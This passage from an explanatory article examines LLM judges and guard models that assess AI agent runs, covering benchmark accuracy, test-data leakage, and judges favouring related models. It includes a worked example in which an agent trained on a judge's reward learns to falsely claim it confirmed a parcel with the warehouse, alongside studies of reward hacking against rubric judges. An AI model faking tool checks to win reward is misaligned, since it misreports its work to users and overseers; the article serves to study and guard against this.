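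The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 38.8% to 82.4% on GPT-5.5's runs. Most existing guards were built for chat and passed nearly every run, so they are easy to beat. A judge that flagged every run as unsafe would score 74% on GPT-5.5's runs and 93% on Gemini's, where it would beat the trained guards. Still, the training clearly helped. The trained guards were more accurate than GPT-5.4 on all four models' runs. They did better on the safe runs of all four and on the unsafe runs of every model except Claude, where GPT-5.4 caught slightly more (82.9% against 81.8%).

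It is unknown whether the four models were new to the guards. Feng and colleagues say the training runs came from OpenClaw but don't name the language model it used, so any of the four may also have supplied training data.

The last two columns contain a more worrying result. The guards missed 9% of GPT-5.5's unsafe runs and 18% of Claude's, and wrongly flagged 42% of GPT-5.5's safe runs and 19% of Claude's. An evaluator relying on them would report unsafe behavior in 78.3% of GPT-5.5's runs and 63.6% of Claude's, a difference of almost 15 points. The benchmark's labels put the rates at 74.1% and 71.1%, a difference of 3 points, and GPT-5.4's verdicts would give a difference of under 5 points. The cause could be the guards' training data or something about the runs. Either way, a judge can have decent accuracy on each of two agents and still badly misstate the difference between them.

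Changing the kind of record can affect a judge more than changing the agent's model. One of the BraveGuard guards scored between 81% and 91% on the four sets of OpenClaw runs and 86.4% on ATBench, but only 57.8% on R-Judge, where it flagged about four in five safe records as unsafe. Feng and colleagues describe this as effective transfer, which overstates the result. AgentDoG's problem was missing unsafe runs. Its Llama version caught 98.4% of the unsafe runs in ATBench, whose trajectories come from the same family of pipelines as AgentDoG's training data, but only 59% of the unsafe OpenClaw runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude.

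### When the judge's score trains the agent

So far the agents have changed for reasons unrelated to the judge, but an agent trained with the judge's score as its reward changes because of the judge. Suppose the kettle shop trains its agent this way, and the judge's one weakness is that it tends to accept the claim "I have confirmed with the warehouse that your parcel arrived" as true, whether or not the agent called the tool.

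1. At first, 99% of runs include the warehouse check and 1% include only the false claim.
2. The judge passes 80% of the honest runs. It marks some of them down because the check shows that the parcel is still in the post and the agent has to disappoint the customer. It passes 90% of the runs with the false claim, which always end well for the customer.
3. Training makes runs with above-average scores more likely, so false claims become slightly more common.
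4. The next batch of runs comes from this changed agent, and the same thing happens again.
5. After many rounds, 60% of runs contain the false claim. The average score has risen from 0.80 to 0.86, but the share of runs that follow the rule has fallen from 99% to 40%.

The judge has not changed since the first day, and it would still get the same accuracy on its original test set. Its false passes have risen from under 1% of the agent's runs to 54% because the agent now mostly produces the kind of run that the judge gets wrong. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the score is supposed to measure, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

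The KL penalty in the GRPO objective limits the drift. For a reward R, a starting model p_ref and a penalty of strength β, the ideal end point of training is

p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x) · exp(R(y) / β)

A difference of 0.1 in expected score therefore multiplies the odds of a false claim by e^(0.1/β). With β = 0.02, the factor is 148, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 3 to 2, the 60% in the example. With β = 0.1, the factor is only 2.7, and false claims stay below 3%. But a penalty that strong would also hold back real improvements by the same factor.

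In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that when they trained a model against a learned reward model, the trained model's true quality rose, peaked and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept rising.

### A judge's score rises while quality falls

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, a study led by the data company Scale AI, found the same pattern with language-model judges. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric of roughly 30 criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that the judge considered satisfied:

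R = Σ_k w_k s_k / Σ_k w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a prompted judge rather than a trained one. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, which is why it wasn't used for the training itself.

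For the 8B model on medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, the training judge was accepting 89.5% of the criteria and the stronger judge 46%. In nearly all their disagreements, the training judge accepted a criterion that the stronger judge rejected.

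The late answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on scientific questions every one reached the length limit. The stronger judge can be wrong, but a constant bias couldn't make the scores it gave fall while the other judge's rose. The empty templates also make a real decline in quality more believable.

Yang and colleagues propose a cheap countermeasure. At each training step they drop a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, using the same selection for all 16 answers to a question so that the scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then pays off only some of the time. On average this merely scales down each answer's advantage over the others, before GRPO rescales it anyway, so any benefit has to come from the added noise. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability f, the variance of that advantage for answer i is

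f(1 − f) Σ_k w_k² δ_k,i²

where δ_k,i is the difference between answer i's result on criterion k and the group's average. The noise is greatest for an answer that leads because of one heavily weighted criterion, and small for one that is slightly better on many. The paper offers this only as an intuition for why dropout might work.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On scientific questions, the 8B model's score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Over steps 400 to 600, the score averaged 57.4% with dropout and 50.4% without. The peaks were about the same, so a developer who could check with a stronger judge and stop at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout.

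The medical gains were at most 3 points, and they are doubtful because nearly every setting had only one training run. The exception was the 4B model on medical questions, which had two runs with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The 3-point gain in the main results comes from using the better run.

Dropout has a further drawback when the judge evaluates agents. Leaving out "confirm receipt before paying" for one step lets the agent skip that check without losing any reward, whereas leaving out a criterion like "uses clear language" does no harm. Dropout also does little about a judge that accepts the agent's claims without checking them, because a false claim can satisfy whichever criteria remain.

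### What retraining the judge repairs

The more direct remedy is to retrain the judge on what the agent now produces. In the kettle shop, the developer would collect recent runs, have people check the tool calls, label the false claims as violations and fine-tune the judge on these labeled runs. The judge should then catch this trick, and its accuracy on the current agent should recover. Runs by other agents are a poor substitute. *Chasing the Tail*, a paper on reward models, argues that the most important errors are among the highest-scoring outputs, where a reward model has to tell excellent answers from very good ones. The model being trained rarely produces such outputs early on, but the paper warns that simply training the reward model on examples from stronger models gives a reward that is wrong for the model being trained.

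Retraining works only if the new labels come from a source that the trick doesn't fool. If the old judge or a teacher model with the same weakness labels the new runs, the false claims enter the training set labeled as good behavior, and retraining reinforces the judge's mistake. A stronger model may help, though outputs that fool one judge can fool others too. Ordinary code or a person with access to the warehouse records is a safer source of labels for tool calls.

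A better judge also doesn't undo what the agent has learned. If some runs still include the check, further training with the new judge will favour them. But if every run in a group contains the false claim, the new judge fails them all, so GRPO has no difference in scores to train on. The developer then has to return to an earlier version of the agent or show it examples of correct runs.

Some problems come from the rubric rather than the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric. When the rubric is flawed, even a strong judge that applies it prefers answers that judges without the rubric consider worse overall. If the shop's rule requires only that the agent call the warehouse tool before paying, an agent can call it, ignore the reply and pay. A perfect judge of that rule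 would pass the run, so the shop needs to rewrite the rule before it retrains anything.

Even when retraining succeeds, the new judge will have other weaknesses, and continued training will push the agent towards them. The developer therefore has to keep retraining the judge and include some older runs in the training set. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, the updated Ministral and Mistral judges lost 1.1 and 1.7 points on the weak models' answers. Scores from different versions of the judge also aren't comparable. If the judge was updated between May and June, an agent that scored 0.86 in May and 0.81 in June may have improved. To check, the developer has to score both versions of the agent with the same judge, preferably one that neither version trained against.

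The fullest version of this would train the judge and the agent together, with fresh labels between rounds. Yang and colleagues changed only the agent, and Feng and colleagues retrained only the guards, so neither study shows whether the weaknesses become rarer with each round or are replaced by others.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric‑Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of planting known biases in a judge, which shows when the model in training starts to exploit one. A developer could help answer this question by planting several biases, retraining the judge against the first one the agent exploits, and counting the training steps before the agent exploits the next.

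## How can test material leak into a judge's training?

A judge's accuracy figure means little if the judge learned from the material in the test. This can happen by accident. If a developer shuffles a folder of agent runs and sets aside a quarter of them for testing, the same tasks, agents and tools will usually appear in both the training and test sets.

| What both sets share | What a high score appears to show | What may explain it instead | Split that removes the overlap |
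|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory, or a close copy | The judge can assess new runs | It memorised the labels | By trajectory, with copies, edited versions and single steps kept together |
| The same task, in a new trajectory | It can assess new tasks | It learned which tasks usually go wrong | By task |
| The same tools | It can assess runs with any tools | It learned which tools appear in bad runs | By tool |
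| The same agent, on new tasks | It can assess any agent | It learned that agent's habits | By agent or model family |
| The same data-generating pipeline | It can detect violations anywhere | It learned how the pipeline writes safe and unsafe runs | By pipeline |

Splitting the data by date, so that test runs come after training runs, keeps out exact copies and can bring in newer agents. But similar tasks still recur, since a shop gets the same kinds of refund request every month. Dates matter more for the base model, whose original training data may have included a public benchmark. Checking the fine-tuning data would not reveal this. R-Judge, for example, came out in January 2024, before any of the models AgentDoG is built on.

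### A random split of twenty runs

Suppose the kettle shop has 20 labelled runs from two agents that each handled five returned items twice. A random draw puts five of them in the test set.

| Returned item | Agent A, first run | Agent A, second run | Agent B, first run | Agent B, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | clean | clean (test) | clean | clean |
| Lamp | violation | violation | violation (test) | violation |
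| Coat | clean (test) | clean | clean | clean |
| Radio | clean | clean | clean | clean (test) |
| Tent | violation | violation | clean | violation (test) |

The agents usually skip the warehouse check for the lamp and the tent, perhaps because those customers threaten to complain. A judge that reads only the item's name and repeats that item's most common label from the training runs would label all five test runs correctly.

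If the developer holds out one item at a time instead, the judge has no label to repeat for that item, so it uses the most common label overall and passes all 20 runs. It is right on 13 of them but catches none of the seven violations.

The split in the table is typical. There are 15,504 ways to pick five runs out of 20, and only 80 of them put all four runs of one item in the test set. So in 99.5% of random splits, every item in the test set also appears in the training set.

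Holding out items still leaves runs from both agents in both the training and test sets. To test on a new item and a new agent at once, the developer could train on agent A's eight runs on four of the items and test on agent B's two runs on the fifth. The other ten runs would go unused, so strict splits need a lot more data.

A real judge reads more than the item's name, so it should gain less from overlap between the training and test sets. Still, Singh and colleagues' judges were less accurate on unseen questions. Overlap can also lower a judge's score. If a safe and an unsafe run share their opening steps, and only one is in the training set, a judge that memorised the opening will mislabel the other.

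### SeekJudge

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a trained judge and check three points at which test material could have influenced it. The judge decides whether an agent operating a computer or phone through the screen did what the user asked. It doesn't look for broken rules, so it could pass an agent that took a forbidden shortcut to the right result.

A run of this kind can contain dozens of screenshots, of which only one may matter for the verdict. Wan and colleagues took 123 runs that a single screenshot could settle and gave an existing judge, CUAJudge, that screenshot together with others from the same run. As they added more, its F1 fell from 68 to 61, whereas meaningless images of the same size did no harm. They therefore designed SeekJudge to read at most two images at a time. One 9B model does four jobs:

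1. It compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes down what changed.
2. It identifies the button or field that the agent clicked.
3. It reads the resulting text timeline and, if it needs more evidence, picks a screenshot and writes a question about it.
4. It answers the question from that one screenshot, then returns to the timeline, for up to eight rounds.

The model then gives the run seven marks from 0 to 100, including separate marks for how much of the task the agent completed, how strong the evidence is for success, and how strong it is for failure. It also assigns each step to one of nine classes, such as "wrong action" or "false claim". A small separate model, the regressor, converts the seven marks into one score, and the run passes if the score is high enough.

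The training data come from about 11,000 runs on 10,905 tasks, mostly on Android and Windows. Two teacher models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, did the four jobs on these runs. Wan and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 45,416 examples of the teachers' work. People labelled only about 20 runs, which the developers used to tune the teachers' instructions.

The table gives F1 on three benchmarks, with success as the class to detect.

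| Judge | AgentRewardBench | OmniGUIRewardBench | CUAStepBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge-9B | 76.6 | 85.1 | 74.2 |
| Same method with untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 62.6 | 83.8 | 68.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | – | – | 77.9 |
| Human expert | – | – | 82.2 |

The second row uses a different base model, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

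CUAStepBench, Wan and colleagues' own benchmark, has 278 runs, with human labels for each run and step. The expert's published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 145 of the runs were successes, so a judge that passed every run would score an F1 of 69. They also imply that SeekJudge and CUAJudge are both about 71% accurate. SeekJudge has a higher F1 because it passes more runs, both good and bad. It found only a third of the errors in individual steps.

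On OmniGUIRewardBench, the two judges also perform about equally well once SeekJudge's pass mark is set to match CUAJudge's rate of false passes. SeekJudge is clearly better only on AgentRewardBench, where, at the same rate of false passes, it recognises 70% of the successes and CUAJudge recognises 54%. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, costs about a hundred times more per run than SeekJudge.

Wan and colleagues then used SeekJudge's score to train two agents on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. On average, these agents' success rate on the test tasks was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of agents trained with OSWorld's own checking programs, even though those programs graded the test. The gain is probably real, since its standard error was 1.15 points, but it was 5.1 points for one agent and 1.5 for the other. Training with SeekJudge also led to less reward hacking than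 training with CUAJudge. For one agent, the pass rate measured by SeekJudge rose 4.2 points more during training than the pass rate measured by the programs. With CUAJudge, the difference was 25 points.

### SeekJudge's three controls

The first control is that the training runs, or distillation data, share no task goals with OSWorld or any of the three benchmarks, according to Wan and colleagues. This separates the data by task but not by website, because the web runs come from five benchmarks, including WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench, and Lù and colleagues built AgentRewardBench largely from runs on those four.

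The judge may therefore have been trained on very similar requests on the same sites. Wan and colleagues don't explain how they compared goals, and a check for identical wording would miss requests that differ only in a product name. Worryingly, SeekJudge's one clear win is on AgentRewardBench. Web runs make up only 5% of the training data, so they probably don't explain the whole lead. Retraining without them would show how much they contribute.

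The second control covers the search for good teacher instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly revised the instructions after reading the cases that went wrong. Wan and colleagues scored the instructions against the 20 human-labelled runs and against progress descriptions that GPT-5.5 wrote for about 1,000 runs. They did not use benchmark labels, which could have let Claude Code fit the instructions to the test.

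But they don't identify those 1,000 runs. If any came from the benchmarks, the instructions could have become tailored to the test tasks, even without labels.

The teachers also influenced which runs went into CUAStepBench. Wan and colleagues kept the runs on which the teachers were unsure, to make the test hard. This removed the runs that the teachers judged confidently but wrongly, and SeekJudge is most likely to have copied those mistakes.

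The third control measures the effect of a leak that did happen. For the headline scores, Wan and colleagues fitted the regressor and chose the pass mark using labelled runs from all three test benchmarks. For the control, they refitted the regressor five times, each time holding out a fifth of the runs for scoring. F1 fell by 0.7 points on AgentRewardBench and 0.5 on OmniGUIRewardBench, but rose by 1.6 on CUAStepBench.

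They split these runs by trajectory and don't mention keeping runs of the same task together, so the split may have the same flaw as the 20-run example. But the regressor takes only seven numbers per run as input, so it can't memorise much about a task. They also fitted it on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. Scores fell below the headline results by at most 4.1 points on CUAStepBench and 1.3 points on the other two benchmarks, so the regressor's exposure to the test data made little difference. These experiments can't detect a leak into the 9B model, though, because they all use the same trained version of it.

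The agent-training results depend on a second regressor. Wan and colleagues fitted it on about 1,000 runs by the untrained agents on OSWorld tasks, with labels from the same programs that grade the test. In the one setting where they replaced it with the first regressor, test success fell from 38.8% to 36.5%. That is still well above the 30.4% for an agent trained with the programs' verdicts, so only part of the gain in that setting came from the second regressor.

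### AgentDoG and the tool split

*AgentDoG* splits its training and test data by tool. The 500 runs of the first ATBench were generated with a library of 2,292 tools, none of which appears in the training data. AgentDoG's 4B version reached 92.8% accuracy on these runs, compared with 61.6% for its base model. This is good evidence that the judge can handle tools it hasn't seen. But the same pipeline produced the training and test runs, with the same risk categories, so the score can't show how well the judge does on runs from elsewhere.

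Tools with different names can also do nearly the same thing. Zheng and colleagues tested whether this matters for StepGuard, which they trained on data with a similar set of risk categories. They converted tool descriptions and user requests into numerical vectors and looked for the closest match in the training data. For a fifth of the cases in the later, 1,000-run version of ATBench, the closest tool description had a similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 is the maximum. Only 0.3% of the cases had a request that similar.

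Retraining the supervised-only version without the 186 examples whose tools closely matched those in the benchmarks raised average accuracy slightly, so similar tools probably hadn't inflated the scores. In another experiment, a judge trained on only two of the eight risk sources scored 74.9% on ATBench cases from the other six, compared with 76.8% for a judge trained on all eight. Neither experiment tests whether a judge has learned the pipeline's writing style.

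If AgentDoG benefits from the shared pipeline, its lead over other judges should be larger on ATBench than on other tests. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is 2.8 points on ATBench, 1.0 on R-Judge and 3.0 on ASSE-Safety, a set of agent records from another group. The ATBench lead is not the largest, but GPT-5.2 was one of the four models that helped label ATBench, which probably raised its score there and narrowed the gap.

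Gemini 3 Flash was not used for the labelling. AgentDoG leads it by 17.2 points on ATBench and 4.5 on ASSE-Safety, but trails it by 3.4 on R-Judge. This pattern is consistent with AgentDoG having a pipeline advantage, although Gemini may have done badly on ATBench for unrelated reasons.

### The larger ATBench is also harder

In April 2026, Li and colleagues published the version of ATBench with 1,000 runs. AgentDoG's accuracy on it was 64.0%, down from the original 92.8%. Zheng and colleagues used the same version and measured 61.9%. Other judges' scores also fell, so the drop doesn't show that AgentDoG's original score was mostly an artefact of overlap. The figures below are accuracy in per cent, from *AgentDoG* for the first version and from Li and colleagues for the second.

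| Judge | ATBench, 500 runs | ATBench, 1,000 runs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, 4B | 92.8 | 64.0 | −28.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6 | 59.2 | −25.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0 | 69.0 | −21.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 76.0 | 62.5 | −13.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 63.0 | 57.7 | −5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6 | 76.4 | +0.8 |

Runs in the new version average about 2.6 times as many tokens, and some contain a risk that enters early but takes effect only several turns later. Qwen3-235B, a general model, neither trained on AgentDoG's data nor helped label the first version, yet its score fell almost as much as AgentDoG's. A harder test therefore probably explains most of AgentDoG's drop. But Gemini 3 Flash did equally well on both versions, so the new one isn't harder for every judge.

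AgentDoG's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged 10% of the safe runs in the first version and 61% in the second. It still caught 89% of the unsafe runs, down from 96%. GPT-5.2's false flags rose from 18% to 41% of safe runs, and its recall fell from 98% to 79%.

One possible reason is that Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe runs from the same scenarios. A judge that had learned to flag suspicious-looking scenarios would flag many of the safe runs too. But a longer run also gives a judge more chances to find something wrong, and we can't use the published scores to tell the two explanations apart.

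Li and colleagues don't mention keeping AgentDoG's training tools out of the new version. Any overlap should have helped AgentDoG, so it can't explain the drop. Any advantage from the related pipeline was evidently too small to keep the score high after the developers changed the recipe.

### AgentDoG on runs from elsewhere

Results on unrelated runs, which don't depend on the version of ATBench, are mixed. On R-Judge, AgentDoG scored 91.8% in its developers' test and 88.7% in Zheng and colleagues' test, while its base model scored about 70% in both. AgentDoG therefore learned a lot that carries over to other people's data, unless the base model had already been trained on R-Judge and fine-tuning helped it draw on that training.

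However, AgentDoG judged only 57 of the 100 hand-checked AI-Q runs correctly. Its accuracy and F1 imply that it caught 34 of the 50 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 27 of the 50 safe ones. StepGuard got 82 right, so most of the runs can be judged correctly. This isn't an independent test, because Zheng and colleagues chose and labelled the runs themselves, and some of the team also worked on AgentDoG and ATBench.

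Feng and colleagues, from another group, found that the Llama version of AgentDoG missed far more unsafe runs in OpenClaw than in ATBench. Its recall on ATBench was identical to the figure in *AgentDoG* for the 500-run version, which suggests that Feng's group used that easier version. But GPT-5.4 caught many more of Claude's unsafe runs in OpenClaw than AgentDoG did, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the misses.

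A company shouldn't expect 92.8% accuracy from AgentDoG on its own logs. We still don't know how much of that figure comes from the shared pipeline, because each of these comparisons changes both the difficulty of the test and the source of the runs.

In a better experiment, the developer would train two judges from the same base model, each on the same number of examples but from a different pipeline, and test both on held-out runs from both pipelines. A harder test set should lower both judges' scores. But if each judge beat the other on runs from its own pipeline, the size of those leads would show how much training and testing on the same pipeline raises a judge's score.

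## Does a judge favour agents it is related to?

Language models that act as judges usually rate their own answers, and often those of related models, higher than other judges do. Nearly all the evidence comes from prompted judges that compare chatbot answers, and very little covers agent runs or trained judges. The one study that tested for favouritism on agent runs found no statistically significant effect.

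A judge can prefer a relative's work for different reasons:

- **Self-preference:** the judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.
- **Preference leakage:** the judge favours a model that was trained on data from the judge itself or from a related model.
- **Justified preference:** the relative's work really is better.

All of these raise the relative's win rate, so the win rate alone can't show whether a judge is biased.

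### Other judges as a control

Suppose the kettle shop is choosing between agents A and B, and its judge is built on the same model as A. Both agents handle the same 500 refund requests, and for each request the judge chooses between the two runs. It picks A's run 62% of the time. Human reviewers comparing the same runs pick A's 52% of the time, and several judges unrelated to either agent pick it 55% of the time on average.

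If we trust the human reviewers, A is slightly better, which justifies 2 of the 12 points above an even split. Judges with no connection to A add another 3 points, which probably reflect a preference language models share, such as one for long explanations. The remaining 7 points are specific to the shop's judge. If the shop had compared its judge only with the human reviewers, it would have estimated the favouritism at 10 points.

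Even the 7 points may not all come from the shared model. The judge could have unusual preferences that happen to suit A. The shop can check this by adding a judge built on B's model and seeing whether it favours B. Chance also affects the result, since with 500 pairs the difference between two judges' win rates has a standard error of up to about 3 points.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied judges that assess a student model trained on synthetic data. They call a judge related to the model that wrote the data in any of three cases:

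- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because it was fine-tuned from it or trained on its outputs.
- They belong to one family, such as different versions or sizes of GPT.

Leakage occurs when the related judge J gives the student's answers a higher average score than an equally capable, unrelated judge J′ would:

E( S_J(y | x) ) > E( S_J′(y | x) )

where y is the student's answer to prompt x. The experiment had four steps:

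1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
2. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen-2.5-14B. They started from versions without instruction training, which might already have contained other models' answers.
3. The students answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.
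4. The models that had written the training data judged pairs of students against each other.

The leakage score for teachers i and j is

PLS(i, j) = ½ · ( (WR(i,i) − AVG(i,j)) / AVG(i,j) + (WR(j,j) − AVG(j,i)) / AVG(j,i) )

AVG(i,j) = (WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)) / 2

where WR(i,j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student. Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%, and its own student 63.2%. The average for GPT-4o's student is 45.95% and for Gemini's 54.05%, so the score is

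½ · ( (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 ) = ½ · (0.199 + 0.169) = 18.4%

Both numerators are 9.15 because, when there are no ties, each is half the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 18.3 points. If the students are about equally good, the leakage score is nearly the same as that gap. The score controls for quality, because both judges read the same answers, but it doesn't show which judge is biased. It would be the same if GPT-4o were fair and Gemini gave its own student 18 points too many.

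To find out which judges were biased, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 questions. Gemini favoured its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

The table gives the scores in per cent, averaged over the two benchmarks. It includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues added later.

| Judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
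| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Leakage is clear in four of the six pairings and absent in the other two, so a judge doesn't always favour a student it has taught. The exact leakage scores are also only a rough guide, because the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard rose from 28.7% to 38.7% when Li and colleagues reworded the judges' instructions.

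### What weakens the leakage

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, where the score was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were close siblings of the teachers (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were more distant relatives (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro).

The leakage weakened much less when it was inherited through another model. Li and colleagues had the Mistral students write training data for a second generation of students, so the second generation never saw an answer by GPT-4o or Gemini. The leakage score was still 19.3% when the students answered the original prompts and 22.3% when they answered new ones. A developer who knows only which model directly wrote an agent's training data could therefore miss a relationship one step further back.

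Leakage also grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it vanished. It was only 5.2% with DPO instead of supervised training. However, the DPO students first learned from human-written text, and the teachers then only chose between pairs of existing answers. The students never copied a teacher's writing, which may explain the drop better than the change of training method.

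Style is probably a large part of what students pass on. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. This test used a newer Gemini judge, so its starting figure is different. Removing the formatting had nearly the same effect. But for Llama and Gemini, neither change removed more than about a quarter of the leakage.

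The judges favoured their own students' answers even though they did no better than guessing when Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers. After training, BERT, a small and much older language model, correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore contain recognisable traces of the teacher, and these can influence a judge even when it cannot identify their source.

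Telling a judge to be impartial didn't help either. Li and colleagues tested this on human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4's students, using a different measure:

ErrorBias = (share of the target's losses that the judge calls wins) − (share of its wins that the judge calls losses)

The bias was 17.8 at first and 18.3 with a warning against favouritism. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 15.6. Estimating the judge's bias on similar, held-out comparisons and subtracting it worked best, reducing the figure to 7.3. It isn't clear which bias this test measured. The appendix describes the pairs as GPT-4's own answer against a student's, and a judge that favoured GPT-4 there would be showing self-preference, not leakage.

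### When the judge learns from the agent

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the assessed model had learned from the judge. A judge trained on an agent's logs instead learns from the model it assesses. Li and colleagues' definition of inheritance also covers this case, but they only tested data generators that had learned from the judge.

A student model trained on GPT-4o's answers learns to write like GPT-4o, and GPT-4o then tends to favour the student's writing. But a judge trained with its input masked from the loss learns which verdicts go with which runs, rather than how to write like the agent, so how it rates the agent's style depends on the labels.

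Suppose the training set contains runs by two agents, and 10% of A's runs and 40% of B's contain a violation. The agents phrase things differently, so the judge can learn to tell them apart. It then reads a new run from each agent. Both runs contain the same ambiguous evidence, which is three times as likely to appear if there was a violation as if there wasn't. For A, the odds of a violation rise from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. For B, they rise from 2:3 to 2:1, or 67%. The judge therefore passes A's run and flags B's.

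This may make the judge more accurate while both agents behave as they did before. But if A's next version writes the same way and breaks more rules, the judge will be too lenient. The judge could instead be too harsh on A if a developer searches A's logs for violations and trains mostly on those. Giving each agent the same share of violations in the training set removes the main reason for the judge to learn this shortcut.

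So we can't use the 23.6% to predict whether a judge trained on an agent's logs will be lenient or harsh towards that agent. The results for model families apply more directly, because developers often build the judge on the same model as the agent, as Sun and colleagues did with CODA. But those results come from prompted judges, and fine-tuning on labelled violations might weaken the favouritism.

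Li and colleagues also found the least leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and more on writing and programming. Whether the kettle agent checked the warehouse before it paid has a definite answer, so a judge should have less room for favouritism there than when it grades the agent's tone.

### Measuring self-preference

Studies of self-preference differ mainly in how they rule out the possibility that the judge's own answers are better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other judges as the reference. They took the win rate a judge gave its own answers and subtracted the win rate from the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. If δ is the true difference in quality and b the judge's bias towards itself, the score is meant to estimate

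E( σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. One of their examples shows justified preference. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. That looks like a slight bias, but the reference judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had if anything been too modest.

Small models had very high scores, including 41.7 points for the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. Chen and colleagues interpret this as stronger self-preference, but it may just be bad judging. If the reference judges gave the smallest model's answers a win rate of 8% against Llama-3.1-70B, a judge that chose at random would give them 50% and score 42 points without favouring either model.

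The same bias also inflates the win rate of a judge's own answers by different amounts, depending on the opponent. With b = 0.4, their win rate rises by about 10 percentage points when they are as good as the opponent's, but by only 1.6 points when a fair judge would prefer them 95% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also report that training two different models on the same data reduced self-preference in both. A plausible explanation is that the models' answers became more alike, so there was less difference between them for either judge to favour. The result is some evidence that a shared source of training data doesn't always increase favouritism.

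Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove the quality difference between answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 models to 100 questions, and two answers counted as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models judged such pairs in both orders. A model's self-preference score is the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer in both orders, minus the share in which it chose an arbitrarily designated answer in both orders when neither was its own.

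For LongCat-Flash-Chat this gave 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307, the highest score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. Llama-3.2-3B scored zero because it almost never chose the same answer in both orders, so a score of zero doesn't always indicate fairness.

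This measure doesn't control for tastes that all the judges share. Because the designated answer is arbitrary, the second share mostly reflects how consistent the judge is. If every judge liked LongCat's style, but GPT-5 and Gemini gave that style no credit in their scores, LongCat would appear biased even if it liked its own answers no more than the other judges did. To rule this out, Yang and colleagues would have to report how often the other 19 models chose LongCat's answers in the same pairs.

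They also tested a remedy in which the judge chooses the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among models with a substantial bias. A reduction of that size would lower LongCat's score from 0.307 to about 0.21, so most of its bias would remain.

### The medical study

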